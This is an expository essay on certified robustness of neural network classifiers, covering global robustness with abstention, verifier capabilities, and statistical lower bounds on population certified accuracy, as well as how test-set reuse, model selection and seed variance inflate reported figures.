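No useful image classifier can meet the requirement that any two images within 2/255 of each other get the same label. An image that the classifier labels "car" can be turned into one it labels "cyclist" in at most 128 stages, with no pixel value changing by more than two brightness steps per stage. The label has to change between two consecutive stages, and those two images are within 2/255 of each other. The same argument works for any positive ε if the input space is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces, so only a classifier that gives every input the same label can meet the requirement.

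A similar argument shows that covering the input space is impossible even with unlimited computing power. If finitely many certified balls covered a connected input space, a continuous path from the "car" image to the "cyclist" image would have a last point in a "car" ball. Just past that point, the path would be in a ball with another label. Because the balls include their edges, the point would belong to both balls and need two labels at once. The certified balls of a classifier with more than one label therefore always leave gaps, and the decision boundary lies in those gaps.

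In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) repair the definition by letting the classifier abstain. Two inputs within ε of each other must then have the same label unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them. The classifier therefore abstains in a strip along every boundary, wide enough that no change of size ε can cross it.

Their network decides when to abstain from a known limit Kᵢ on how fast each score can change. If label j has the highest score yⱼ, the network computes

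y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all other labels i,

and abstains unless yⱼ is greater. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the winning score falls and a rival's score rises as fast as the limits allow. With both limits equal to 1 and ε = 0.5, a score of 4.0 for "cyclist" beats 2.5 for "pedestrian", because 2.5 + 1.0 is only 3.5. If "pedestrian" scored 3.2, the total would be 4.2 and the network would abstain.

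Whenever the network answers, the original classifier gives the same label everywhere within ε of that input. Any two inputs up to 2ε apart therefore satisfy the repaired definition, because if the network answers on both, the point halfway between them lies in both certified balls and the two labels must agree. The same holds for any classifier that answers only when a sound certifier issues a certificate. The road-camera team could therefore build a globally robust system from the certifier it already has.

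A confidence threshold can serve the same purpose. Many classifiers convert their scores into percentages, and the highest is the classifier's confidence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the property. In the asymmetric version, if the confidence at x exceeds a threshold τ, the classifier must give every input within ε of x the same label as x. In the symmetric version, this is required only for those nearby inputs where the confidence also exceeds τ.

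With a threshold of 80%, a small change that turns a 95% confident "dog" into a 60% confident "cat" violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one. The symmetric version suits a system that rejects answers at or below the threshold, and for such a system it is equivalent to the definition with abstention.

### What the 2026 verifiers can prove

For an ordinary network, without known limits on its scores, global robustness is much harder to prove than local robustness. A local proof covers changes around one fixed input, while a global proof must cover two inputs that can both lie anywhere. If a certifier treats them separately, it ignores the limit on how far apart they can be. For instance, it would allow two values that each range from 0 to 1 to differ by 1, even if they are never more than 0.1 apart. TwoSafe, the tool by Athavale and colleagues, avoids this by carrying a separate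 bound on the difference through every layer.

The previous tool had handled networks with up to 15 units. TwoSafe handled one with 500 units and 561 inputs that recognises a person's activity from wearable sensors. With inputs scaled to run from −1 to 1, it proved the asymmetric property for changes of up to 0.001 at every threshold tested, from 60% to 99%, in less than three seconds each. For changes of up to 0.01, it proved the symmetric property at thresholds of 90% and 99%, found a counterexample at 60%, and ran out of time at the thresholds in between.

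On an ACAS Xu network, TwoSafe's proofs covered only part of the input space, with three of the five inputs confined to narrow ranges. The hardest proof took almost two hours. Such proofs may also be vacuous, because a network satisfies both properties automatically if its confidence never exceeds the threshold. Athavale and colleagues found inputs with confidence above the threshold for their other networks, but not for the ACAS Xu network.

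Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger networks, with between 305 and 9,518 units, in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. An existing tool solved 115 of 817 problems, and their method then solved another 204, leaving about 60% unsolved. Their property limits how much an output score can change and does not directly concern the label. For images, both inputs had to lie in a box around a chosen image, with a half-width between 2/256 and 12/256. These proofs are "global" in that they compare any two inputs in the box, but they cover only the surroundings of a known image.

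Global proofs currently work for ordinary networks only if they are small, with a few hundred inputs, which rules out a network for a road camera. Networks like those of Leino and colleagues can be much larger because the limits on their scores hold everywhere, which provides the proof without a search.

### Correctness and abstention

Even a complete global proof would not show that the answers are right because, like a local certificate, it does not involve the true label. For example, one MNIST test image labeled 7 falls in a region, defined by one of Geng and colleagues' activation patterns, where every input provably receives the label "1". Someone may also have tampered with an input before it arrives, and Cullen and colleagues point out that an adversarial example can have its own certificate.

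A global proof also does not limit how often the system abstains. A classifier that always abstains is globally robust, as Leino and colleagues acknowledge. They measure how useful their networks are with a certified fraction, which was 63% on MNIST at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. The network abstained or gave a wrong answer on the other 37% of the test images.

If the road camera answered only when its certifier issued a certificate, it would answer on 650 of the 1,000 test images, 30 of them incorrectly, and abstain on the other 350. The robustness guarantee would hold for every image the camera could take, including those from places and weather the team never tested. But the number of correct answers and abstentions next month would depend on which images the camera took, especially how many it took at night.

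## From the test set to the population

The certificates for the 1,000 test images do not cover the images that the road camera will take next month. But if the test images are a random sample from the population that future images will also come from, the count of 620 gives a lower bound on the population certified accuracy p, the probability that an image from that population is both correctly classified and certified. Under a few more assumptions, p is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy under attack.

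### What the inference assumes

The full argument has six premises:

- The team fixed the classifier, the certifier and the radius ε before drawing the test images.
- The test images are independent draws from one population D, and their labels are correct.
- Future images, before anyone tampers with them, come from the same D.
- Nobody changes an image by more than ε, in the distance that the certificates use.
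- No change of that size alters an image's true label.
- The certifier is sound.

The lower bound on p requires only that the classifier and certifier are fixed and that the test images are drawn independently and labelled correctly. The bound could be too high if, for example, the team had used these same images to pick the best of ten classifiers, or if hundreds of the images showed the same parked car. The premise about future images makes p relevant to next month's images, and the other three premises extend the forecast to images that someone has altered.

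D is the population the team sampled. If all 1,000 images come from one junction in June, p describes that junction in June, and a camera elsewhere may do better or worse. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) includes the same caveat about its own bounds, which concern coding agents tested on randomly rewritten tasks. Those bounds hold for the distribution that generated the rewrites, not for the code agents work on in practice.

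Only the original images have to come from D. The argument still works if an attacker's altered images look like nothing in the test set, as long as each is within ε of an original from D. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which replaces computationally heavy certificates with a statistical check that needs less computation, makes the same distinction between the clean input and its altered version. Without that distinction, the inference would be useless against attacks, since adversarial examples are unusual by design.

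### From certified images to accuracy under attack

Mangal and colleagues call p the verified robust accuracy, and their Theorem 5.3 connects it to attacks. They model an attacker as any rule that looks at an image x and picks a change δ of size at most ε, possibly at random. Each such rule turns D into a new population D′ of altered images. With p as defined above, the theorem is

p ≤ accuracy of F on D′, for every such D′.

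For the proof, let F*(x) be the true label of an image x, and suppose that x counts towards p. Then F(x) = F*(x), because the prediction is correct. Whichever change δ the attacker picks, the certificate ensures that F(x + δ) = F(x), and the premise about true labels ensures that F*(x + δ) = F*(x). So F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ), which means the classifier is right about the altered image. At worst it gets all the other images wrong, so its accuracy under attack is at least p.

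The paper states the theorem with "less than", although its proof gives "at most". The strict inequality fails for a classifier that is correct and certified on every image, because then p = 1 and no accuracy can exceed 1.

Mangal and colleagues also require images with different true labels to be at least 2ε apart. The proof never uses this condition, which already follows from the stability of the labels. If two such images were closer than 2ε, the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would have both true labels.

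### When the true label changes as well

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested a case where true labels change inside the certified balls. Their network had a certified fraction of 87% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They altered randomly chosen test images within that radius, trying to make people read a different digit. An automated method guided by the nearest image of another digit succeeded on 37% of the images, and people editing by hand succeeded on 88%.

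The network agreed with human readers on only 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the hand-made ones. Both figures are far below 87%, but no certificate was false, because the network kept its original answer, as certified, on images that now showed something else.

Distances between images in a dataset, the usual evidence for stable labels, do little to reveal this problem. Yang and colleagues found that every MNIST test image is at least 0.812 from the nearest training image with a different label, more than twice the radius of 0.4. The closest two training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, slightly less than twice the radius, but no image in the dataset lies within 0.4 of one with a different label. The altered digits do lie that close, but they are not in the dataset.

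For photographs the premise is easier to accept, because the certified radii are much smaller relative to the images. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes a Euclidean change of 19, which is 38 times the radius of 0.5 common on ImageNet. Smaller edits might also change the label, but probably not edits within that radius. For the road camera, the premise holds if the "true label" means what was on the road, because tampering with the image file cannot change that. If it means what a person would see in the altered picture, the team has to check that the label stays the same.

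Some images have no certain label, such as a photograph of an animal's back that could belong to a cat or a dog. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, treat such labels as probabilistic. They estimate, without knowing the true probabilities, that this uncertainty limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.49% for any classifier. The limit falls as the ball grows, so it does not carry over to other radii and distance measures, such as those at which LipNeXt reached 81.7%. Uncertain labels may keep p low, but a sampling bound on p remains valid because p is also defined for random labels.

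### Allowing for the luck of the draw

The team knows the share of its test images that are correct and certified, p̂ = 620/1,000, and wants to know how far p could be below it. Let Zᵢ be 1 if test image i is correct and certified, and 0 otherwise. Each Zᵢ has mean p, and p̂ is the average of all n of them. The danger is that a lucky draw has pushed p̂ above p by some margin m or more. For any t > 0,

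P(p̂ − p ≥ m) ≤ e^(−tnm) · (E[e^(t(Z − p))])ⁿ ≤ e^(−tnm + nt²/8).

The first step is Markov's inequality, by which a positive quantity can exceed a high threshold only rarely if its average is low. It applies here to e^(tn(p̂ − p)), whose average splits into n equal factors because the draws are independent. The second step uses a lemma that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved for any variable confined to a range of length 1. The choice t = 4m makes the exponent as small as possible and gives

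P(p̂ − p ≥ m) ≤ e^(−2nm²).

This is Hoeffding's inequality in the one-sided form that *Guaranteed Monte Carlo Methods for Bernoulli Random Variables* (2014) uses for yes-or-no data. According to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024), Masashi Okamoto had already proved it for proportions in 1959. Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable error probability δ and solving for m gives the margin:

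m = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, p is greater than p̂ − m. For δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the margin m is 3.9 percentage points, so the lower bound is 58.1%. With 100 images, 62 of them correct and certified, the margin is 12.2 points and the bound is 49.8%, so the team could not claim that at least half the population is correct and certified. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and a margin of one point takes about 15,000.

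### The exact binomial bound

Hoeffding's inequality works for any outcome between 0 and 1, which makes it more cautious than necessary when every outcome is 0 or 1. In that case the count follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson method, from 1934, uses this directly. It looks for the value of p at which a count of 620 or more would occur in exactly 5% of test sets:

P( Binomial(1,000, p) ≥ 620 ) = 0.05.

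The solution is p = 59.4%, which the team reports as its lower bound. A count this high would be even less likely for any smaller p. Software can compute the solution directly, because for k successes in n draws it is the δ-quantile of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, a formula that *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) rederives. The exact bound is never below Hoeffding's, because Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a count this high to at most 5% at p = p̂ − m, so the value of p where that chance is exactly 5% cannot be lower.

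| Correct and certified | Share | Hoeffding bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 of 100 | 62% | 49.8% | 53.3% |
| 620 of 1,000 | 62% | 58.1% | 59.4% |
| 6,200 of 10,000 | 62% | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 96.1% | 99.7% |

All the bounds in the table are one-sided, at 95% confidence. "Exact" here means that the guarantee holds at every sample size, not only in the limit of very large ones (*Exact, narrow and fast*, 2026). The error probability can still be smaller than 5%, because counts are whole numbers.

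Many textbooks instead use a normal approximation, which subtracts 1.645·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) from p̂. For 620 of 1,000 this gives 59.5%, close to the exact bound. But for 1,000 of 1,000 the subtracted term is zero, so the lower bound is 100%, which no finite sample can justify. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying the reliability of automated control policies, rejects such approximations for this reason and uses Clopper–Pearson. Near 0% and 100%, where safety claims usually lie, approximate intervals miss the true value more often than their stated confidence allows.

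### What the 95% refers to

Suppose the team repeatedly drew a fresh set of 1,000 images from D and computed the exact bound each time. In at least 95% of those sets, the bound would not exceed p. In the rest, the set would happen to include too many easy images, and the bound would be too high. The team has only one set and cannot tell which kind it is. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 400 times in 1,000 tosses. Its chance of heads probably lies between 0.3 and 0.5, but it may not, because those tosses may have been an unlikely run.

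The 95% is therefore a property of the procedure, not the share of future images that are safe. Raising the confidence level lowers the bound surprisingly little. At 99.9%, the exact bound for 620 of 1,000 is still 57.1%.

The bound also applies to p, the long-run share, and the share in any batch of future images varies around p. If p were exactly 59.4%, the share in the next 1,000 images would fall below that about half the time. A bound on the share in the next 1,000 images has to allow for random variation in both the test set and the new batch, and by the normal approximation it would be about 58.4%.

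The calculation also does not identify which images are safe. It uses only the total number of successes on the test set. If a different 620 images had succeeded, the bound would be the same, so it cannot contain any information about which kinds of image succeed. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* states that its marginal guarantee is "not conditional on any particular input, class, or subpopulation", and the same is true of this bound.

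If the team treats its 900 day images and 100 night images as random draws from all day images and all night images, it can bound the certified-robust share of each group separately. The exact bounds are 64.0% for day and 13.7% for night. To find out whether a particular new image is safe, the team has to run the certifier on it.

### A test set without failures

The exact bound is easiest to work out by hand when the certified fraction is 100%. If all n test images are correct and certified, the equation for the bound reduces to pⁿ = δ, so the bound is δ^(1/n). For 1,000 images and δ = 0.05, this is 99.7%. A population in which about 3,000 images per million are misclassified or uncertified would still produce a perfect test set of this size one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, if n images produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence.

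To bring that rate down to one in a million, the team would need about three million test images with no failures. Certifying them one after another would take more than ten years at 110 seconds per image, the time Cohen and colleagues needed on ImageNet. The same formula, applied to noisy copies of one image, sets the largest radius that randomized smoothing can certify.

### An interval for the 2019 ImageNet figure

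Cohen and colleagues reported a certified fraction of 49% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, based on 500 images, of which about 245 were correctly classified and certified. The exact one-sided 95% lower bound on the population fraction is 45.2%, and the two-sided 95% interval runs from 44.5% to 53.5%. A method that scored 46% on another 500 images would therefore not clearly be worse. Certifying all 50,000 validation images would shrink the margin from about 4.5 points either way to about 0.4.

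This interval treats the 500 images as a random draw, and it does not allow for the fact that Cohen and colleagues reported the noise level that did best at this radius. It also has to allow for false certificates, since smoothing issues one with probability up to α = 0.001 on an image where it should not. The correction in their Appendix D covers this for a fixed test set. For a population the adjustment is simpler, because drawing an image and drawing the noise for it together make one independent trial. Let q be the probability that the program counts a random image as correct and certified, and let p now be the probability that the smoothed classifier really is correct and robust on it. Then

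q ≤ p + α(1 − p), and so p ≥ (q − α)/(1 − α).

With q at least 45.2%, the bound on p is only about 0.05 percentage points lower. The choice of images adds far more uncertainty here than the noise in the certifier.

### Testing for safety against a named attack

In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) reach a population guarantee without certificates by attacking a random sample of images. They fix one type of attack and a limit on the size of the change, and list the settings an attacker could choose, such as the number of steps. For each setting λ, the adversarial risk R(λ) is the probability that a random image is classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. The largest of these risks is R*.

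The researchers then test the hypothesis that the model is unsafe, meaning that R* is above a threshold α (a different quantity from the α in smoothing). They reject it only if the attack succeeds rarely enough on n independent calibration images. For each setting, they compute a p-value, which is an upper bound on the probability of so few successes if R(λ) were above α. They declare the model safe if the largest p-value over all settings is at most ζ. Using the largest keeps the test valid however many settings there are. If R(λ) is above α for some setting, that setting's p-value is at most ζ with probability at most ζ, and the other settings can only make the test harder to pass.

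In the experiments, n = 1,000, α = 10% and ζ = 5%. With these values, a model passes if the worst attack setting succeeds on no more than 80 of the 1,000 images. A plain binomial test would allow 84. Feng and colleagues' formula allows fewer because it includes a safety factor that yes-or-no outcomes do not need. Attacking every image with every setting takes a long time, so the researchers search for the worst setting with an optimisation algorithm and prove that a stricter cut-off can compensate for the search error.

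Feng and colleagues say their work stands out because it gives a population guarantee, and they describe earlier approaches, including those of Cohen and colleagues and of Wong and Kolter, as certifying only the empirical risk, which is the risk on the test set. This is a fair description of the percentages in those papers, but certificates can also support a population guarantee. Subtracting Hoeffding's margin from the certified fraction on held-out images turns it into a statement about the population, as Mangal and colleagues had pointed out in 2023. PROSAC's calibration set, like the road camera's test set, must consist of independent draws from the population of interest.

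The two guarantees differ more in which attacks they cover. The bound of 59.4% for the camera holds against every change within ε. PROSAC's guarantee holds only for the attack that the researchers ran, with the settings on their list, and a stronger attack could break many more images. Even within that list, R* is calculated for an attacker who uses one setting for all images. If one setting breaks 6% of images and another breaks a different 6%, R* is 6% and the model can pass at a threshold of 10%, although an attacker who tries both settings on each image breaks 12%.

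PROSAC works on networks that are too large for most certifiers. Feng and colleagues applied it to nine ImageNet models and found that larger models were generally harder to attack. Their test passes a model whose risk is above α at most 5% of the time, but it does not limit how often a safe model fails. They say that, "loosely speaking", the risk is below α with a probability higher than 1 − ζ, though the test does not assign a probability to the risk itself.

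### Random changes to a language model's prompts

A 2026 result for language models combines per-example certificates with Hoeffding's inequality in much the same way, but for random changes. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, study classification prompts that somebody has reformatted or mistyped without changing the meaning. Their certificate for one prompt guarantees a correct answer with probability at least 1 − φ when the change is random. In Remark F.4 they extend this to new prompts. If s of m independently drawn prompts have a certificate, then with probability at least 1 − ψ over that draw,

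P(correct on a new, randomly changed prompt) ≥ (1 − φ) · max{ 0, s/m − √( ln(2/ψ) / (2m) ) }.

The term under the root is the two-sided Hoeffding margin, and the factor 1 − φ accounts for the random changes that can fail under a certificate. The remark also assumes that the change is drawn independently of the prompt.

These guarantees are weak because the sample is small. Zhou and colleagues hold out 15% of 200 examples per task, which is 30 prompts, and set φ = 0.1 and ψ = 0.05. The margin is 24.8 percentage points. Even if all 30 prompts had certificates, the guarantee would be only 67.7%, and with seven or fewer it would be zero. The guarantees they report, averaged over tasks, range from 0% to 19.0% for the original models and reach at most 42.8% after a correction that makes the models more stable. At this sample size, the exact binomial bound would raise the best possible guarantee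 from 67.7% to 81.4%.

A larger sample would not make this a guarantee against attackers. Zhou and colleagues state that the changes they study are not adversarial. With φ = 0.1, a certified prompt may fail on one in ten of its random variants. A user who mistypes a word will rarely produce a failing variant, but an attacker can search for one and use it every time.

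## Independence, reuse and selection

The road-camera team's lower bound of 58.1% assumes that the classifier was fixed in advance and that the test images are independent. Both assumptions are easy to break in practice. Trying many classifiers on the same images and keeping the best breaks the first, and taking the images from a few videos breaks the second. Every certificate stays valid in both cases, but the bound may be too high.

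### The best of 100 classifiers

Suppose the team trains 100 classifiers, certifies all of them on the same 1,000 images and keeps the one with the highest certified fraction. If each has a population certified accuracy of exactly 60% and they fail on unrelated images, the selected classifier's certified fraction would still be about 63.9% on average, because at least one of the 100 is likely to score well above 60% by chance. The exact 95% lower bound is too high at most 5% of the time for a single classifier, but it would be too high for the selected one about 99% of the time.

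To correct for this, the team needs a margin m that holds for all M classifiers at once. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an excess of m or more to e^(−2nm²). The chance that at least one of M events happens is at most the sum of their chances, a rule known as the union bound, so

P( p̂ⱼ − pⱼ ≥ m for at least one classifier j ) ≤ M·e^(−2nm²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

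m = √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin grows from 3.9 points for a single classifier to 6.2 points for the best of M = 100. If the selected classifier has 620 correct and certified images, its lower bound is 55.8%, or 56.8% using the exact binomial method with an error probability of δ/M. Because M appears inside a logarithm, the margin is only 7.8 points even for 10,000 candidates. But M has to count every classifier that could have been selected, including discarded ones, which teams easily forget.

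The correction is more cautious than necessary when the classifiers fail on the same images, because a lucky draw then raises all their scores together. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) makes this point about reused test sets in general. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) found that networks trained for certification share many failures. They tried to certify six such networks on 10,000 MNIST images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. They could certify all six on 9,180 images, compared with about 6,816 expected if failures were independent. For 452 images, they could certify none of the networks, though independent failures would have produced almost no such images.

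Shared failures also make it easier to compare two classifiers on the same test set. Suppose one succeeds on 620 of 1,000 images and the other on 600, with 30 images on which only the first succeeds and 10 on which only the second does. The standard error of the two-point difference is then 0.6 points. If each classifier had a separate test set of 1,000 images, the standard error would be 2.2 points, and the same difference would be little evidence that the first classifier is better.

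### When scores shape the next model

The union bound is valid only if the list of M classifiers does not depend on their test scores. In ordinary development, an engineer looks at the latest score to decide what to change, so later classifiers depend on earlier scores. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the two-sided version of the union-bound correction and explains that this dependence invalidates it.

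For example, 100 classifiers that guess at random on a two-label task will each score slightly above or below 50% on 1,000 test images. Someone who sees the scores can reverse the answers of every classifier below 50% and then combine all 100 by majority vote. The combined classifier gets about 60% of the test images right but still only 50% of new ones. This 10-point gap is well above the 6.2-point margin because the final classifier was built using the test scores.

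According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), the worst-case error for k models chosen in this way is of the order of √(k/n), compared with √(log(k)/n) for a fixed list. One remedy is to use a fresh test set for every model. To keep a margin of 3.9 points for 100 models, the team would need about 2,540 images per model, or 254,000 in all. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe an algorithm that needs less data. It lets people check many successive models against one held-out set and provably prevents them from overfitting to it.

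### Tuning on the test set

The measured damage from reusing a test set is usually much smaller than the worst case. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure it. In each run, they trained models with 30 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are choices people make before training, such as the learning rate. They picked one winner by validation score and another by test score, then compared the two winners' test accuracy.

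On CIFAR-10, picking by test score raised accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points. The largest gain was 2.81 points, on a text task with fewer than 3,000 examples. When the researchers picked every model by test score, the ranking of the models hardly changed. A ranking is enough for someone choosing between training methods, but the camera team needs the accuracy figure itself, which was too high in all these cases. Random search is also a mild form of reuse, since no setting depends on an earlier score. The study measured ordinary accuracy, not certified accuracy.

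Researchers who train networks for certification often tune on the test set. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) calls this "seemingly standard practice" and follows it to allow comparison with earlier results. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) checked the effect on CIFAR-10 by tuning four training methods once on the test set and once on a fifth of the training images. The networks tuned on the test set always had better combinations of accuracy and certified fraction at a radius of 2/255, and almost always did at 8/255.

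Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance. But part of the gap may come from setting aside a fifth of the training images, which leaves fewer to learn from and lowers the results unless the final networks are retrained on the full set.

### A different noise level for each radius

Papers on randomized smoothing often select in a less obvious way, by reporting the best noise level separately for each radius. Mao and colleagues list results for one smoothing method on CIFAR-10 at six noise levels, including these two:

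| Noise level σ | Accuracy | Certified fraction at 2/255 | Certified fraction at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 65.47% | 51.98% | 8.96% |
| 1.50 | 39.86% | 31.41% | 14.57% |

These are the best noise levels for the two radii. A summary that quotes 51.98% at the small radius and 14.57% at the large one combines results from two classifiers, and a user who installs either gets only one of those figures.

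The choice of noise level also needs the selection correction. With six levels, 1,000 images and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.9 points. Reporting several radii for one fixed classifier requires no correction, because the ordinary Hoeffding margin holds at every radius simultaneously. This follows from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, in the sharp form that Pascal Massart proved in 1990.

### Images that resemble each other

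Because certification is slow, researchers often certify only the first 100 or 1,000 images in the test file. This is as good as a random sample if the file is in random order. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, notes that the CIFAR-10 file is shuffled. A road camera usually saves its images in chronological order, so the first 100 might all come from one sunny morning. The team would then expect about 67 successes, the rate for day images, and would learn nothing about the rate for night images.

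A random choice of frames does not help if they all come from a few videos. Suppose the 1,000 images are 20 frames from each of 50 videos, and that the correlation ρ between the outcomes of two frames from the same video is 0.5. With an overall success rate of 62%, this means that if one frame is correct and certified, another from the same video is too with probability 81%. The variance of the certified fraction is then

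Var(p̂) = ( p(1 − p)/n ) · ( 1 + (b − 1)ρ ),

where b is the number of frames per video. The extra term arises because each frame shares part of its luck with the b − 1 others. Here the factor in the second bracket is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 frames are worth about 1,000/10.5 ≈ 95 independent images. By the normal approximation, the 95% lower bound falls from 59.5% to about 53.8%.

Taking more frames from the same 50 videos would barely help, because they would never be equivalent to more than 50/0.5 = 100 independent images. Taking 10 frames from each of 100 videos is equivalent to 182 independent images, and taking one frame from each of 1,000 videos is equivalent to 1,000.

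If the team does not know ρ, it can treat each video as a single draw whose outcome is the share of its frames that are correct and certified. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to these shares, and with n = 50 it gives a margin of 17.3 points. The resulting 44.7% bound is low, but it holds however strongly the frames within a video depend on each other, provided the videos are independent.

### Ten seeds and 100 inputs

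A random seed determines the chance elements of training, such as a network's initial weights. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Minh Le and Phuong Cao measured how much certification results depend on the seed. They trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to recognise frost in satellite images of Mars, changing only the seed within each group. They stopped training when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images.

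They then ran a leading certifier on each network for the first 100 test inputs, with a limit of five minutes per input. To see whether a seed that did well on some inputs also did well on others, they split the inputs into two halves of 50 and correlated the ten networks' results on one half with their results on the other. The percentages below are certification rates as they define them, not certified fractions.

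| Images | ℓ∞ radius | Mean certification rate | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 96.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 83.4% |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 points | 41.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 31.1% |
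| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 points | 45.5% |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 points | 57.6% |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 73.3% |

The accuracy of the same networks varied by only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images. Le and Cao conclude that improvements reported without confidence intervals are unconvincing, and that a seed that does well by chance may not do well on new data.

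The standard deviation across seeds estimates how much the certification rate would change if someone trained the network again with the same recipe. The camera team has one finished network, whose population certified accuracy p is fixed. The uncertainty about p comes from the choice of test images, and the results of nine networks that the team will never install do not affect it. If the team retrains its network every month, though, the old figure is weak evidence about the new network, which needs its own certification.

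The MNIST differences between seeds are far too large to be noise from the choice of inputs, which would produce a standard deviation of at most about 5 points with 100 inputs. But the differences also reflect the researchers' choice of radii, which span the range where the mean rate falls from high to low. The mean rate drops by 59 points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, so in that range a shift of only 0.001 in the radii a network can withstand changes its rate by about 30 points.

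The low correlations on the Mars images are to be expected even if some networks really are better, because each half has only 50 inputs. For a network with a true rate of 62%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 6.9 points across random sets of that size. The ten networks differed by only 5.9 points over all 100 inputs at radius 0.0006. On MNIST, the differences between networks are much larger than the noise, so the halves agree.

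The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it is lengthened, predicts that a correlation of 31.1% between halves of 50 would rise to about 98% between halves of 5,000. The 31.1% is itself uncertain, because it is the lowest of six correlations and, with ten networks, its 95% interval runs from about −40% to 79%.

Jordan applied the same method to accuracy, using 60,000 training runs and two halves of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images each. After full training, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. With halves that large, a correlation near zero shows that the seeds hardly differ in quality. Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's result extends to certified robustness. Their MNIST data support this doubt, since seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other.

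Le and Cao also reject the suggestion that people pick the best seed, which they call tuning after the fact. Their objection is right if the same inputs are used both to choose the seed and to compute the reported figure. Choosing a seed on one set and certifying the network on another is sound. They argue that a large gain from changing the seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of its task. This may be true, but neither the certificates nor the bound on p depends on the network having learned it.

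### Whether published gains survive equal tuning

Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the largest gains, from 2.04 to 9.85 points, in 11 papers on certified robustness. But their own networks had ordinary training, while most of those papers concern networks trained to be certifiable. For such networks, Mao and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.68 points across three seeds, and Kaulen and colleagues found at most about 0.5. Neither study covers every method in the 11 papers, but for the methods they do cover, differences between seeds do not explain a gain of several points.

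Unequal tuning is a more serious problem. Researchers tend to tune their new method carefully and copy the older method's result from an earlier paper. Mao and colleagues therefore reimplemented six training methods in one program, with the same network design and certifier, and tuned them all. The oldest, interval bound propagation (IBP), trains a network using a simple range of possible values at each layer. The table shows by how many percentage points the best newer method's certified fraction exceeded IBP's.

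| Test set and ℓ∞ radius | Lead in the published results | Lead after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The large gains on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet mostly remain, but at the larger radii the newer methods' lead over IBP almost disappears. On MNIST at 0.3, the best newer method averages 93.90% over three seeds and IBP averages 93.82%, a difference smaller than either method's standard deviation.

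Most of the change on MNIST at 0.3 came from improving the old method, IBP. Its published figure was 93.10%, the same settings gave 93.18% in the new program, and better settings gave 93.80%. Mao and colleagues warn that they cannot fully separate the effect of tuning from that of their corrections to the code. They also say that the published figures were the best of three seeds. With a standard deviation of 0.68 points, picking the best of three adds almost 0.6 points on average.

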